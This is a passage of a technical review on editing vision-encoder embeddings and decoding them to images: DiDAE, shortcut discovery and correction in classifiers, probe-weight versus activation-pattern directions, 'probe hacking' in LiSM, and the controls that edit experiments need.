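Without labels, DiDAE can use the principal components, which it computes by singular value decomposition (SVD). On the Square images, the components separated the two kinds of brightness but mixed horizontal and vertical position. This is because SVD can find the plane that contains both positions but doesn't single out one pair of axes within it. Bender and Morik point out that the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are no more correct than (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The choice still matters to an analyst, because an edit along a diagonal axis moves the square both sideways and upwards. If a classifier that depends only on horizontal position then changes its prediction, the analyst can't tell which movement caused the change.

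In the experiments that used edited images to correct a classifier, SVD did almost as well as Procrustes on Square. But the task and its shortcut were based on the two kinds of brightness, which SVD had separated. SVD might have done worse if the shortcut had been one of the positions.

A sparse autoencoder can supply many more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Bender and colleagues tested this with Sparse Numbers, a dataset whose images each show about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. In their examples, switching off one atom removed the matching number from the picture and left the others alone. But they kept only examples where re-encoding showed that exactly the chosen atom had switched off, so the pictures don't show how often the edit works. They had also trained the encoder to recognise the numbers, which makes this an easier case than CLIP.

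### Finding the water jet

With 6,144 atoms, decoding every edit would be slow. Bender and colleagues narrow the list with a lasso regression, which predicts the classifier's score y_i for image i from the image's scores a_i along all the atoms:

$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\beta \cdot a_i + b - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

The second term sets most of the weights in β to zero. The atoms with non-zero weights become candidates, ranked by their number of verified flips.

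The fireboat test checks whether the ranking can find a known shortcut. A probe trained on all the photographs of fireboats and lifeboats was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to correct. Bender and colleagues therefore strengthened the shortcut by keeping only the training images of fireboats for which the dictionary's water-jet atom was active and of lifeboats for which it was inactive, 1,406 images in all. They left the test images unchanged.

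The water-jet atom ranked first. It produced 444 flips in embedding space, of which 109 survived in the decoded images and 92 passed the re-encoding check. An atom automatically labeled "hertfordshire" produced the second-most flips in embedding space, 309, but only 4 of them passed the check. An analyst who relied on the embeddings alone would have thought this atom nearly as important as the water-jet atom.

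The missing flips may be due to the stand-in rather than the decoder. The stand-in works on CLIP embeddings and the real classifier on DINOv3 embeddings, so the stand-in may use features that the classifier doesn't. Applying the stand-in to the re-encoded picture would help separate the two causes. If the stand-in's score has changed sign but the real classifier's label has not changed, the stand-in was a poor model of the classifier. If the score has not changed sign, the decoded picture did not preserve the edit.

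The re-encoding check is lenient because it tests only the sign of the change, so a random change would pass about half the time. The water jet passed in 92 of 109 cases (84%), which is clearly better than chance. It is also better than the 64.4% that Gu and colleagues found for single patch features in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, although they did not restrict their test to edits that flipped a label. The check also ignores every other feature, so an edit that added a jet but also changed the boat could still pass. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, measured such side effects in edited pictures of blood cells, with a classifier built on DINOv3. The feature they meant to change moved 4.1 to 14.3 times more than the others. However, they trained their generator together with the classifier's features, so its pictures are not decoded from DINOv3's embedding alone.

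The fireboat test also favours the method because the atom that was used to select the training images was later among the candidates. The shortcut therefore matched one dictionary atom almost exactly. A shortcut spread across several atoms, or missing from the dictionary, would be harder to find.

### Freight cars and railway tracks

For freight and passenger cars, Bender and colleagues used the ImageNet photographs without planting anything in them. Only four atoms had verified flips. The one with the most, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the label. "Tracks" was second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti was third. The tracks shortcut was new, but Neuhaus and colleagues had already used real photographs to identify graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, which independently supports the graffiti result.

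The name "tracks" is slightly misleading, because the edited pictures show that the atom represents a central view down a receding railway line. These pictures often contain no car, but the classifier still labels the empty tracks as freight cars. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the classifier has only two classes and must choose one even when there is no car. Neuhaus and colleagues tested classifiers with 1,000 classes, and those still labeled graffiti as "freight car".

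The shortcut also causes few errors on real photographs. Among those with tracks, the classifier mislabelled 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Retraining on edited images raised its accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of car type and tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain is smaller than the 0.9 percentage points (1/28 divided by 4) that would come from correcting a single freight car with tracks. The edited pictures are good evidence that this view of a railway line can change the classifier's decision, but a larger test set is needed to tell whether retraining corrects the problem.

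### Correcting the classifier

The retraining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses edited images as extra training data. A teacher, either a person or a classifier without the shortcut, checks each edit that changed the classifier's prediction. If the edit changed the object itself, the procedure discards the picture. If it changed only the shortcut, the procedure adds the picture to the training set with its original label, so a fireboat without its water jet is still labeled a fireboat. A person can also judge all the edits along a direction at once, but this works only if the direction changes the same thing in every photograph.

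Bender and colleagues measure success as the share of the remaining errors that retraining removes:

$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here A is accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and shortcut. For the fireboats, A rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, a gain of 58.4. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on images without a water jet but by only 0.5 on images with one, as expected if retraining had weakened the classifier's reliance on the shortcut.

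They compared DiDAE with gradient-based methods on three tasks. In each task, they corrected a ResNet-18 classifier trained on images in which the shortcut always or almost always predicted the label. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, and SCE is the strongest gradient-based method in the comparison.

| Method | Gain on Square | Gain on CelebA | Gain on Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
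| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

DiDAE does worse than SCE on Square. The square and the background occupy separate parts of the picture, which suits SCE because it edits one region at a time. DiDAE's lead on Camelyon17 is uncertain, because its gain had a standard deviation of 10.0 over four runs and SCE's figure comes from a single run. On CelebA, DiDAE had an advantage the other methods lacked, because its dictionary came from labels for hair colour and sex, the features the test was about.

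On Square, DiDAE produces about 48 counterfactuals per second and SCE produces 0.02. On CelebA, however, SCE flipped the classifier's decision for 96.5% of faces and DiDAE for 58.9%. Bender and colleagues counted a flip only if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changed its label, which excludes many adversarial changes. DiDAE's rate is lower partly because it tries to change one feature at a time. If a classifier uses both hair colour and sex, a man whose hair is edited to blond still has one feature that points to "not blond", so the label may stay the same even when the edit is good. SCE's successful edits often included masks and textures that don't belong on a face.

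The comparison also depends on how DiDAE recovers the original image's noise. In one run, switching from DDIM inversion to the edit-friendly method raised DiDAE's gain on CelebA from 21.3 to 32.7 but lowered it on Square from 88.6 to 79.2. With DDIM inversion, DiDAE would have come close to SCE on Square and fallen slightly below it on CelebA. In Bender and Morik's January results, which used DDIM, SCE did better on both tasks.

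### Why deleting one direction is not enough

If a classifier relies on one direction, deleting that direction from every embedding would seem simpler than making new images. Bender and colleagues tried this with linear probes on the frozen encoders. They removed the shortcut's direction and retrained the probe:

| Correction of a linear probe | Gain on Square | Gain on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the shortcut's direction | 53.4 | 22.6 |
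| Retrain on edited images | 84.7 | 70.6 |

Bender and Morik attribute the difference to redundancy, meaning that the encoder represents the shortcut along several directions and deletion removes only one. For example, suppose changing a person's sex shifts the embedding by 0.8v + 0.6u, where v and u are at right angles. Deleting v leaves 0.6u, which the new probe can use. They argue that editing the picture changes all these directions at once, because the encoder processes the edited picture from the beginning.

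Redundancy is only part of an explanation, though, because the choice of direction is as important as the number of directions. Deleting the combined direction 0.8v + 0.6u would have removed the whole shift. More generally, let d be the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without the shortcut. Deleting the component along d gives both groups the same mean, so no linear score can differ between them on average. Procrustes makes the directions for sex and hair colour perpendicular, which may turn the direction for sex away from d. If the cosine between the direction for sex and d is 0.8, deleting the direction for sex leaves 60% of the difference between the means.

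Choosing d is also difficult when the training data are biased. In 98% of the CelebA training images, hair colour and sex go together, so a difference computed from those images contains both. Deleting that difference would remove much of what the classifier needs. Bender and Morik mention this risk as a second reason deletion may do worse.

Retraining also had the advantage of up to 800 additional training images and a teacher's verdicts. A useful control would retrain the probe on the edited embeddings z′ without decoding them. These embeddings vary the shortcut only along v, so if redundancy explains the difference, they should work much worse than embeddings computed from the decoded pictures. If they work equally well, the extra examples and verdicts matter more than redundancy.

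Huang and colleagues showed that evidence spread over many features can still be removed as a unit. Their classifier takes patch vectors from all 12 layers of a frozen DINOv3 model and adds up evidence from 144 learned features. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images in a set of skin images and on 5% of the others. Twelve features came to respond to the dot. When they grouped the 144 features into six axes, one end of a single axis held 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. Removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0% on test images where the dot marked other conditions instead of melanoma.

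This is compatible with the results for CLIP. Huang and colleagues removed evidence from an already trained classifier, which couldn't relearn the dot from other features. Bender and colleagues retrained their probe after the deletion, so it could use any remaining trace of the shortcut.

### When an edit rebuilds the scene

Far fewer of the flips in embedding space persisted after decoding on ImageNet than on CelebA or Square. Many of the edits whose flips did persist were also much larger than intended. For example, the edits for tracks often produced a new scene instead of adding rails to the original one.

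Bender and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of the data is the cause. Aligned portraits form one connected group, so a straight step from one face usually leads to another plausible face. Photographs of trains include side views, stations, close-ups and empty tracks, which may form separate groups. To change the label, the decoder might have to jump from one group to another. They say they have not tested this.

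The tracks may have a simpler explanation. If the atom represents a central view down a railway line, raising its coefficient in a side view of a train should change the whole composition. The new scene would then be a correct rendering of the edit, and the expectation that the atom would add rails would be wrong.

The decoder could also be the cause, because the ImageNet experiments used a representation autoencoder and most of the CelebA experiments did not, but a test on CelebA makes this less likely. When Bender and colleagues trained such a decoder on CelebA, 48.8% of its edits flipped the classifier's prediction, compared with 53.0% for the usual decoder, and the changes were at least as well confined to one feature. However, decoding faces is easier than decoding all of ImageNet, so the test doesn't rule out the decoder.

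One could test the idea of separate groups by raising the tracks coefficient in small steps and looking for sudden jumps in the re-encoded embeddings, like those on the path from a pug to an espresso. If the embeddings instead moved steadily towards the view along the tracks, the atom's meaning would be enough to explain the new compositions. Repeating the test on side views alone would show whether edits stay smaller when the photographs are more alike.

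## What an edited image can prove about the encoder

Suppose an analyst adds a direction for "wet" to the DINOv3 embedding of a dry street, and the decoder draws a wet street. It is tempting to conclude that DINOv3 represents wetness along that direction. This follows only if four premises hold:

- The water comes from the embedding, and the decoder did not add it because of what it learned about streets in training.
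- The edited embedding lies within the data support.
- The chosen direction caused the change, and another edit of similar size would not have done so.
- The direction reflects how the encoder organises images, and is not one of many that would give the same picture.

### Pictures that owe little to their input

Research on brain scans gives the clearest reason to doubt that a decoder draws only what its input contains. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that translate a person's brain activity into features such as CLIP's, then use a diffusion model to reconstruct the photograph the person was looking at. One method's published results showed, for each photograph, the most similar of five generated pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data across the test photographs, separately for each measured point in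 the brain, so the data no longer contained information about the photographs. Generating five pictures and keeping the most similar one still gave convincing results.

Selection alone can produce a resemblance. If an unrelated picture has a one in five chance of resembling the photograph, the best of five will resemble it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Chance resemblance was likely in this dataset because the training and test photographs came from the same 40 or so groups, such as giraffes and tennis. When Shirakawa and colleagues used a dataset that included simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked quite different from the shapes.

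An encoder's output is much less noisy than a brain scan, and when RCDM generates images from an unedited embedding, the embeddings of those images are mostly close to the original. Such a complete failure is therefore unlikely for unedited embeddings. It is harder to rule out for edits, because papers tend to show a few chosen examples, and an edit meant to add something common, such as grass behind an animal, will often seem to succeed by chance.

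In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review the same problem in attempts to reconstruct pictures that people only imagine. They propose measuring how much a picture's score depends on the brain signal, using a baseline from within the same category, but they have not yet validated the measure. For an edit, the strictest baseline is the unedited embedding of the same photograph. The analyst decodes it as many times as the edited one, selects pictures in the same way, and counts how often the street is wet without the edit.

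A harder test is to train the decoder without images of what the edit is meant to produce. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs digits from low-resolution images. When its training data contained no 1s, 3s or 4s, it produced clear hallucinations. An analyst could likewise train a decoder on images without wet streets. If it still drew a wet street from the edited embedding, it could not be repeating a scene from its training data. The colour-swap experiment with SigLIP 2 came close to this test, since the reconstructor had never been trained on swapped photographs. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the decoder might be unable to draw what was missing from its training data.

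Even then, the decoder may add details that usually accompany the requested one. Comparing images decoded from several noise samples won't reveal an added detail if it appears in all of them. Re-encoding the image won't reveal it either if the encoder ignores that detail, because the image will have the right embedding with or without it.

### Embeddings that no image has

A picture's appearance, strange or ordinary, is a poor guide to whether its embedding lies within the data support. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) shows that, even without any edit, diffusion models blend nearby groups of training images and so draw things that never occurred in the data, such as hands with extra fingers. A strange picture therefore doesn't prove that its embedding was outside the support.

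It is better to check the embedding itself. The distance to the mean embedding is a crude measure, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(z') = \sqrt{(z' - \bar z)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z' - \bar z)}$$

where z′ is the edited embedding, z̄ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of real embeddings, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

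Take an imaginary encoder with two outputs, one for the wetness of the street and one for the greyness of the sky. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the wetness of an average image by 2 without changing its greyness gives (2, 0), which has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.6. Making the sky greyer as well gives (2, 1.8), which is a longer step but has a Mahalanobis distance of only 2.0. Images with a wetness of 2 have an average greyness of 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a greyness of 0 is about four standard deviations too low. A decoder's training data would contain almost no embeddings like (2, 0).

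Mahalanobis distance works best if the embeddings form a single cloud. CLIP's embeddings form a hollow shell, so their mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 although no photograph's embedding lies near it. An analyst should therefore also compare the distance from z′ to its nearest real embeddings with the usual distance between neighbouring real embeddings. Neither check is conclusive in a space of a thousand dimensions, where even a large collection of photographs leaves most of the support unsampled.

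### Probe weights and the way the data vary

Many edits use the weights of a linear probe as their direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defined a concept's direction this way, as the vector perpendicular to a flat boundary between examples with and without the concept. But the weights are chosen to separate the two groups, and moving an embedding along them need not change it the way embeddings of real images change.

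The difference comes from the covariance. If a probe gives an image the score s = w · z, then images whose score is higher by 1 differ from the others, on the best linear estimate, by

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) calls the vector *w* a filter and the vector *a* an activation pattern. The filter extracts the property from the data, while the pattern describes how the data change with the property. For a single probe, the two point in the same direction only if *w* is an eigenvector of Σ, which is always the case when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

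In the example of the street and the sky, a probe for wetness has weights (1, 0), because the first coordinate alone encodes wetness. The pattern is (1, 0.9). Moving along the weights makes the street wetter under the same sky but produces an unusual embedding, while moving along the pattern produces a typical embedding but also turns the sky grey. Both edits raise the probe's score by the same amount, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

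Now suppose that the second coordinate has nothing to do with wetness. Wet streets have the mean (1, 0) and dry streets (−1, 0), and within each group both coordinates rise and fall with the brightness of the photograph, again with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. The best linear classifier for equally common groups has weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

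where Σ is the covariance within each group. The classifier uses the second coordinate to subtract the effect of brightness, which cuts its error rate from 16% to 1%. But as a direction for editing, w is misleading. Starting from the average dry street and moving along w until the score matches that of the average wet street gives (0.10, −0.99). The first coordinate has covered only 55% of the distance between the groups, and the second has fallen by 1. This resembles the embedding of a wet street in a darker photograph. The pattern Σw points along (1, 0), which changes the wetness and leaves the brightness alone.

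| What the coordinates share | Probe weights | Pattern | Edit along the weights | Edit along the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet streets usually have grey skies | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | Wetter, same sky, unusual embedding | Wetter, greyer sky, typical embedding |
| Both vary with the photograph's brightness | (1, −0.9) | (1, 0) | Wetter and darker | Wetter only |

Haufe and colleagues give a more extreme case of the second kind, in which the best classifier weights a measurement with no information about the groups twice as heavily as the informative one.

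For a yes-or-no property, the pattern is the difference between the two groups' means. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared mean differences with probe weights in networks trained on labels. They added timestamps to images of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and altered the parts of synthetic birds, then compared each image with a version that lacked the change to measure the true shift in the network's activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the mean difference was closer to the true shift than the probe weights were, although the probe separated the two groups better. The direction that best separates two groups may therefore not be the best one for editing.

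The mean difference performed well when the researchers had inserted the property themselves, but it is still not a safe default, because in ordinary photographs it also captures whatever else tends to appear with the property. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the property would show which direction is right, but such pairs are rare.

### Probe hacking

In *Linear Probes Can Guide*, Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026) found that a probe can detect a change that does not appear in the picture. Their framework, LiSM, steers a generator that produces DINOv3 embeddings from noise in 100 steps. At each step, the generator predicts the finished embedding, a grid of 256 patch vectors. A linear probe computes a score from this prediction, and LiSM adds a correction intended to raise the score. After the last step, the RAEv2 decoder turns the embedding into an image.

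The probe needs no training on noisy embeddings. An ideal generator predicts the average of all the finished embeddings Z that are still possible, given the noisy state z_t, and a linear score r of an average equals the average of the scores:

$$r\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid z_t]\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(Z) \mid z_t\big]$$

LiSM guides sampling instead of editing a finished embedding, and it involves no original photograph. After each correction except the last, the generator can still adjust the rest of the embedding to match, which isn't possible when αv is added to a finished embedding.

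Even so, a correction along the probe's weights can produce the requested probe score without making the requested change to the picture, which Wang and colleagues call probe hacking. For each request, they scored the final embedding with the probe and the decoded picture with a separate network. They measured hacking as the gap between the two scores, counting negative gaps as zero.

They tested two kinds of global request, for a class of object and for a property of the scene, and two kinds of local request, for the outline of the object and for the positions of an animal's joints. One simple method, Iso-Cov, always moves the prediction straight along the probe's weights. Its average gap was 5.9 points on the global tasks and 72.2 on the local ones:

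| Request | Iso-Cov: probe's score | Iso-Cov: separate network's score | No guidance: separate network's score | Fit-Path: separate network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 100.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Scene property | 100.0 | 96.7 | 15.7 | 91.9 |
| Outline | 100.0 | 34.9 | 27.9 | 77.2 |
| Joint positions | 99.8 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 89.5 |

On the local tasks, the pictures were barely closer to the request than pictures generated without guidance. The probe and the other network also differ on real photographs, where their agreement was 77.9 out of 100 for outlines and 88.4 for joints, but those differences are much too small to explain the gaps of 65 and 79 points.

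Results on local and global tasks may differ because of how the edits change the patches. For a global request, Iso-Cov adds the same vector to every patch, which shifts the whole picture consistently. A local request changes patches in different ways, and the features that the correction left alone may still encode the old content. The decoder may rely on those features.

Global requests can fail this way too. Wang and colleagues also adapted DDNM, an older image-restoration method, to make the smallest correction that meets the probe's requirements. For class requests, the edits met those requirements every time, but a separate classifier recognised the requested class in only 0.2% of the pictures. The smallest change that moves an embedding across a linear probe's boundary is in the direction of the probe's weights, so an edit designed to flip a probe with as little change as possible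 risks the same failure.

Their best method, Fit-Path, reduced the average gap over all four tasks to 4.7 points. It shifts the generator's input along the probe's direction u, observes how the predicted embedding changes, and uses this change as the correction:

$$\Delta \propto f_\theta(z_t + \tau u,\, t) - f_\theta(z_t,\, t)$$

where f_θ is the generator's prediction and τ is the size of the shift. For an ideal generator and a very small τ, Δ points along Σ_t u, where Σ_t is the covariance of the embeddings that are still possible. This is the same product of covariance and probe direction as in the two-dimensional example. The correction changes the probed feature together with whatever usually changes with it.

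Following the covariance did not improve results on every task. When Wang and colleagues replaced Iso-Cov's straight correction with one based on the generator's derivative, which corresponds to a very small τ, the average score rose from 26.7 to 71.4 on local tasks but fell from 94.0 to 50.0 on global ones. Early in sampling, the direction of the generator's response to a global request depended on the size of the shift, so the derivative predicted that response poorly. Fit-Path avoids this problem by using a larger τ.

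A method can have a small gap and still change more than was requested. When Fit-Path steered the scene, a classifier recognised the intended object in 56.9% of the pictures, compared with 85.8% without guidance. Some requests were for unusual combinations, such as a motor scooter on the ocean, but the drop still shows that a picture can meet the request while making the object less recognisable.

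Wang and colleagues repeated the test with MAE and SigLIP 2, refitting the probes and covariances but keeping the other settings. Fit-Path's geometric mean over the four tasks was 73.3 for MAE, 82.6 for SigLIP 2 and 86.7 for DINOv3. MAE did poorly on classes (47.5) but well on joints (87.4), which matches how well linear probes predict each property from its embeddings. The method therefore works without text supervision. But each encoder needs a generator trained on its own embeddings, so the scores also depend on how good that generator is.

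Fit-Path's success is evidence that a property is linearly readable and that a generator can produce embeddings with that property, but not that adding one vector to a finished embedding would produce the same picture. Iso-Cov's failure is more relevant to editing, because moving along a readable direction was not enough even with the generator's help. The plain-gradient edits that Gu and colleagues tried on DINOv3 failed in a similar way.

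### Comparing the edit with other edits

If an image changes after an edit to its embedding, almost any edit of the same size might have changed it. One can control for this by moving the embedding the same distance in random directions. With 19 random directions, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the chosen direction has the largest effect by luck.

Ding's experiments with the plane for viewing direction in PixArt-α show that random directions can be too easy or too hard to beat. Removing all variation within a random plane hardly affected how well later layers represented viewing direction, but it could hardly have had much effect, because that plane held only 0.2% of the features' variance, compared with 31% for the plane under study. A fairer control removed a comparable amount of variation elsewhere. It changed the generator's output almost four times as much as removing the plane for viewing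 direction did, yet barely affected the readout of viewing direction. A large change in the output evidently doesn't show that an edit has affected the intended property.

Shifting the features gave different results. The 180° rotation within the plane under study had left the readout about 90° off at the next layer. A shift of the same length along the two largest principal components outside the plane left it only 9° off, and a shift in a random plane left it 27° off. The random shift may have caused a larger error because features vary so little in a random plane that the shift took them outside their usual range.

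An analyst should therefore use both kinds of control. One set of directions should have the same step length as the edit. For the other, the step should be the same number of standard deviations, where the standard deviation along a unit vector v is

$$\sigma_v = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$$

All the edits should start from the same photographs and noise. If the analyst chose the direction from thousands of candidates because its pictures looked good, the comparison should use new photographs, because the best of many random directions would also look good on the photographs used to select it.

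These controls can rule out a general effect of disturbing the embedding, but they don't show which part of a mixed direction changed the image. A direction for wet streets that also contains grey skies would make the picture look wetter than any random direction would, though the sky might be the main reason it looks wet.

### One direction among many

A probe's score is very little evidence of which direction the encoder uses. Moving along v raises the score whenever w · v is positive, where w is the probe's weight vector, and this is true of half of all directions. Each patch vector in DINOv3-L has 1,024 numbers. In a suitable basis, requiring a particular increase in the score fixes only one of them and leaves the other 1,023 free. The decoded image rules out many of the remaining directions, but more than one is still possible.

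Wang and colleagues compared ten ways of correcting the generator with the same class probe, and five of them gave the requested class in 89% to 92% of pictures. Two of the five moved straight along the probe's direction, and the other three used the generator's response to a shift in its input. A picture of the right dog therefore isn't enough to tell which correction produced it. The generator's later steps may have reduced the differences between the corrections, so edits to finished embeddings still need the same comparison.

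Converting the weights to a pattern doesn't remove the ambiguity. Haufe and colleagues prove that each probe has exactly one pattern, but warn that the pattern is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the probe. Probes fitted with different penalties or on different photographs may give different patterns.

The case would be stronger if different methods produced directions that agree. An analyst could compare a mean difference from one set of photographs, an atom from a sparse autoencoder and the actual shift between paired photographs, all without a decoder. If they agree, and the same vector also works on kitchens, carpets and streets, it is less likely to be an accident of the method. This is a demanding test for the present example, because Sonthalia and colleagues found that the change from dry to wet seldom transferred between kinds of image.

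A direction can also exist in the embeddings without the encoder having learned it. A network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input, including brightness and colour. Bordes and colleagues trained a decoder for a randomly initialised ResNet-50 and compared its samples with those for trained versions. The same comparison would be useful for edits. The analyst would fit a direction and a decoder for the untrained network and repeat the experiment. If brightness edits worked equally well, the direction would still exist in the trained encoder's embeddings, but self-supervised training would not be needed to explain it.

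A fair comparison needs a new decoder for the untrained network, since the original decoder wasn't trained on that network's embeddings. The two decoders may differ in quality, so a worse edit from the untrained network doesn't prove that training created the direction. Krey and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual changes in the embedding avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a decoder.

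### Who judges the picture

An edited picture should be scored by a network that had no part in choosing the edit. Wang and colleagues also tested methods that steer generation with a classifier applied to the decoded picture. With one of these methods, Universal Guidance, the steering classifier assigned the requested class to 94.2% of the pictures, but an independent classifier did so for only 18.5%. The method had found images that suited the steering classifier in particular, even though that classifier took pixels rather than embeddings as input.

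For the same reason, re-encoding the picture with the encoder whose embedding was edited cannot be the only test. It can show that the picture's embedding has moved towards the requested one, but the encoder may produce that embedding for a picture in which a person sees no water. Models trained differently provide a better test, and human raters should not know which pictures were edited.

The result also depends on what the judge is asked. Shirakawa and colleagues removed one of the 40 groups of photographs from the training data, then predicted CLIP features for that group from brain activity. In many cases, none of the predictions matched the correct group. Yet when each prediction was compared with just the correct photograph and one random photograph, the correct one was the closer match more often than chance. Similarly, a judge asked only whether an edited street looks wetter than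 a random picture could approve a street with no water on it. It is better to ask the judge what the picture shows and, separately, whether the buildings, sky and camera angle have changed.

### The controls together

No published edit described so far has passed all of these tests. For the wet street, a complete experiment would include the following:

| Control | Result that would weaken the claim | What could still be wrong if the edit passes |
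|---|---|---|
| Several noise samples for the original and edited embeddings, all shown | Unedited embeddings give wet streets about as often | The decoder always adds the same accompanying details |
| Random directions with the same step length | Many of them also make the street wet | The chosen direction mixes several properties |
| Directions matched for variance | They have an equally large effect on wetness | The chosen direction mixes several properties |
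| Re-encoding each picture | The embedding doesn't move as requested, or other features move as much | The encoder and decoder share an error that people would notice |
| A second decoder, trained separately | The street stays dry or something else changes | Both decoders learned the same habits from similar photographs |
| A judge independent of the encoder and the edit | The judge sees no water | The judge responds to a grey sky instead of the water |
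| An untrained encoder with its own decoder | The edit works equally well | The two decoders differ in quality |

The second decoder should differ in more than its starting weights. A sampling decoder and a deterministic one, trained on different photographs, would be less likely to make the same mistake. The colour maps for SigLIP 2 have the further advantage that Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted them to pairs of real embeddings without using the decoder. Where such pairs are available, comparing embeddings directly gives stronger evidence than adding more decoders.

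Among the controls, more noise samples and random directions require only computing time, while a second decoder or an untrained encoder requires a new training run. The random-direction control, applied to Bender and colleagues' procedure, would show how many verified flips to expect by chance.

### When the picture doesn't change

If an edit meant to make a street look wet leaves it dry, the encoder may not represent wetness, or the problem may be the edit direction, the step size or the decoder. Training the decoder with noise, normalising the patch vectors or starting from an inverted photograph can each keep an edit from showing in the decoded image.

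The analyst can help separate these causes by decoding the unedited embeddings, f(x) and f(x′), of two real photographs of the same street, one dry and one wet. Shirakawa and colleagues used a similar recovery check for the brain-scan methods, giving the generators each photograph's true features instead of features predicted from brain activity. The text-guided methods still produced pictures that matched the photograph's subject but not its appearance, so better brain data could not have fixed the problem.

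If the embeddings of the dry street x and the wet street x′ are almost identical, the encoder has lost the difference, and no edit based on its output can reliably restore it. If the embeddings differ but both decode to dry streets, the decoder has failed. If f(x′) decodes to a wet street, the decoder can draw the change, and the fault is probably in the edit. The analyst can then compare the direction and length of the edit vector with those of the real shift, f(x′) − f(x).

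LiSM is a large-scale example of this last case. Iso-Cov and Fit-Path used the same encoder, decoder and probes, but when the separate network scored their pictures on joint positions, Iso-Cov got 20.5 and Fit-Path got 89.5. The decoder could draw the requested poses and the probe could read them, so neither explains Iso-Cov's failure. Its corrections brought the probe's output to the target without changing the embeddings in the way the decoder needed to draw the pose. If Wang and colleagues had tried only Iso-Cov, they might have concluded that editing DINOv3's embeddings can't control an animal's pose.
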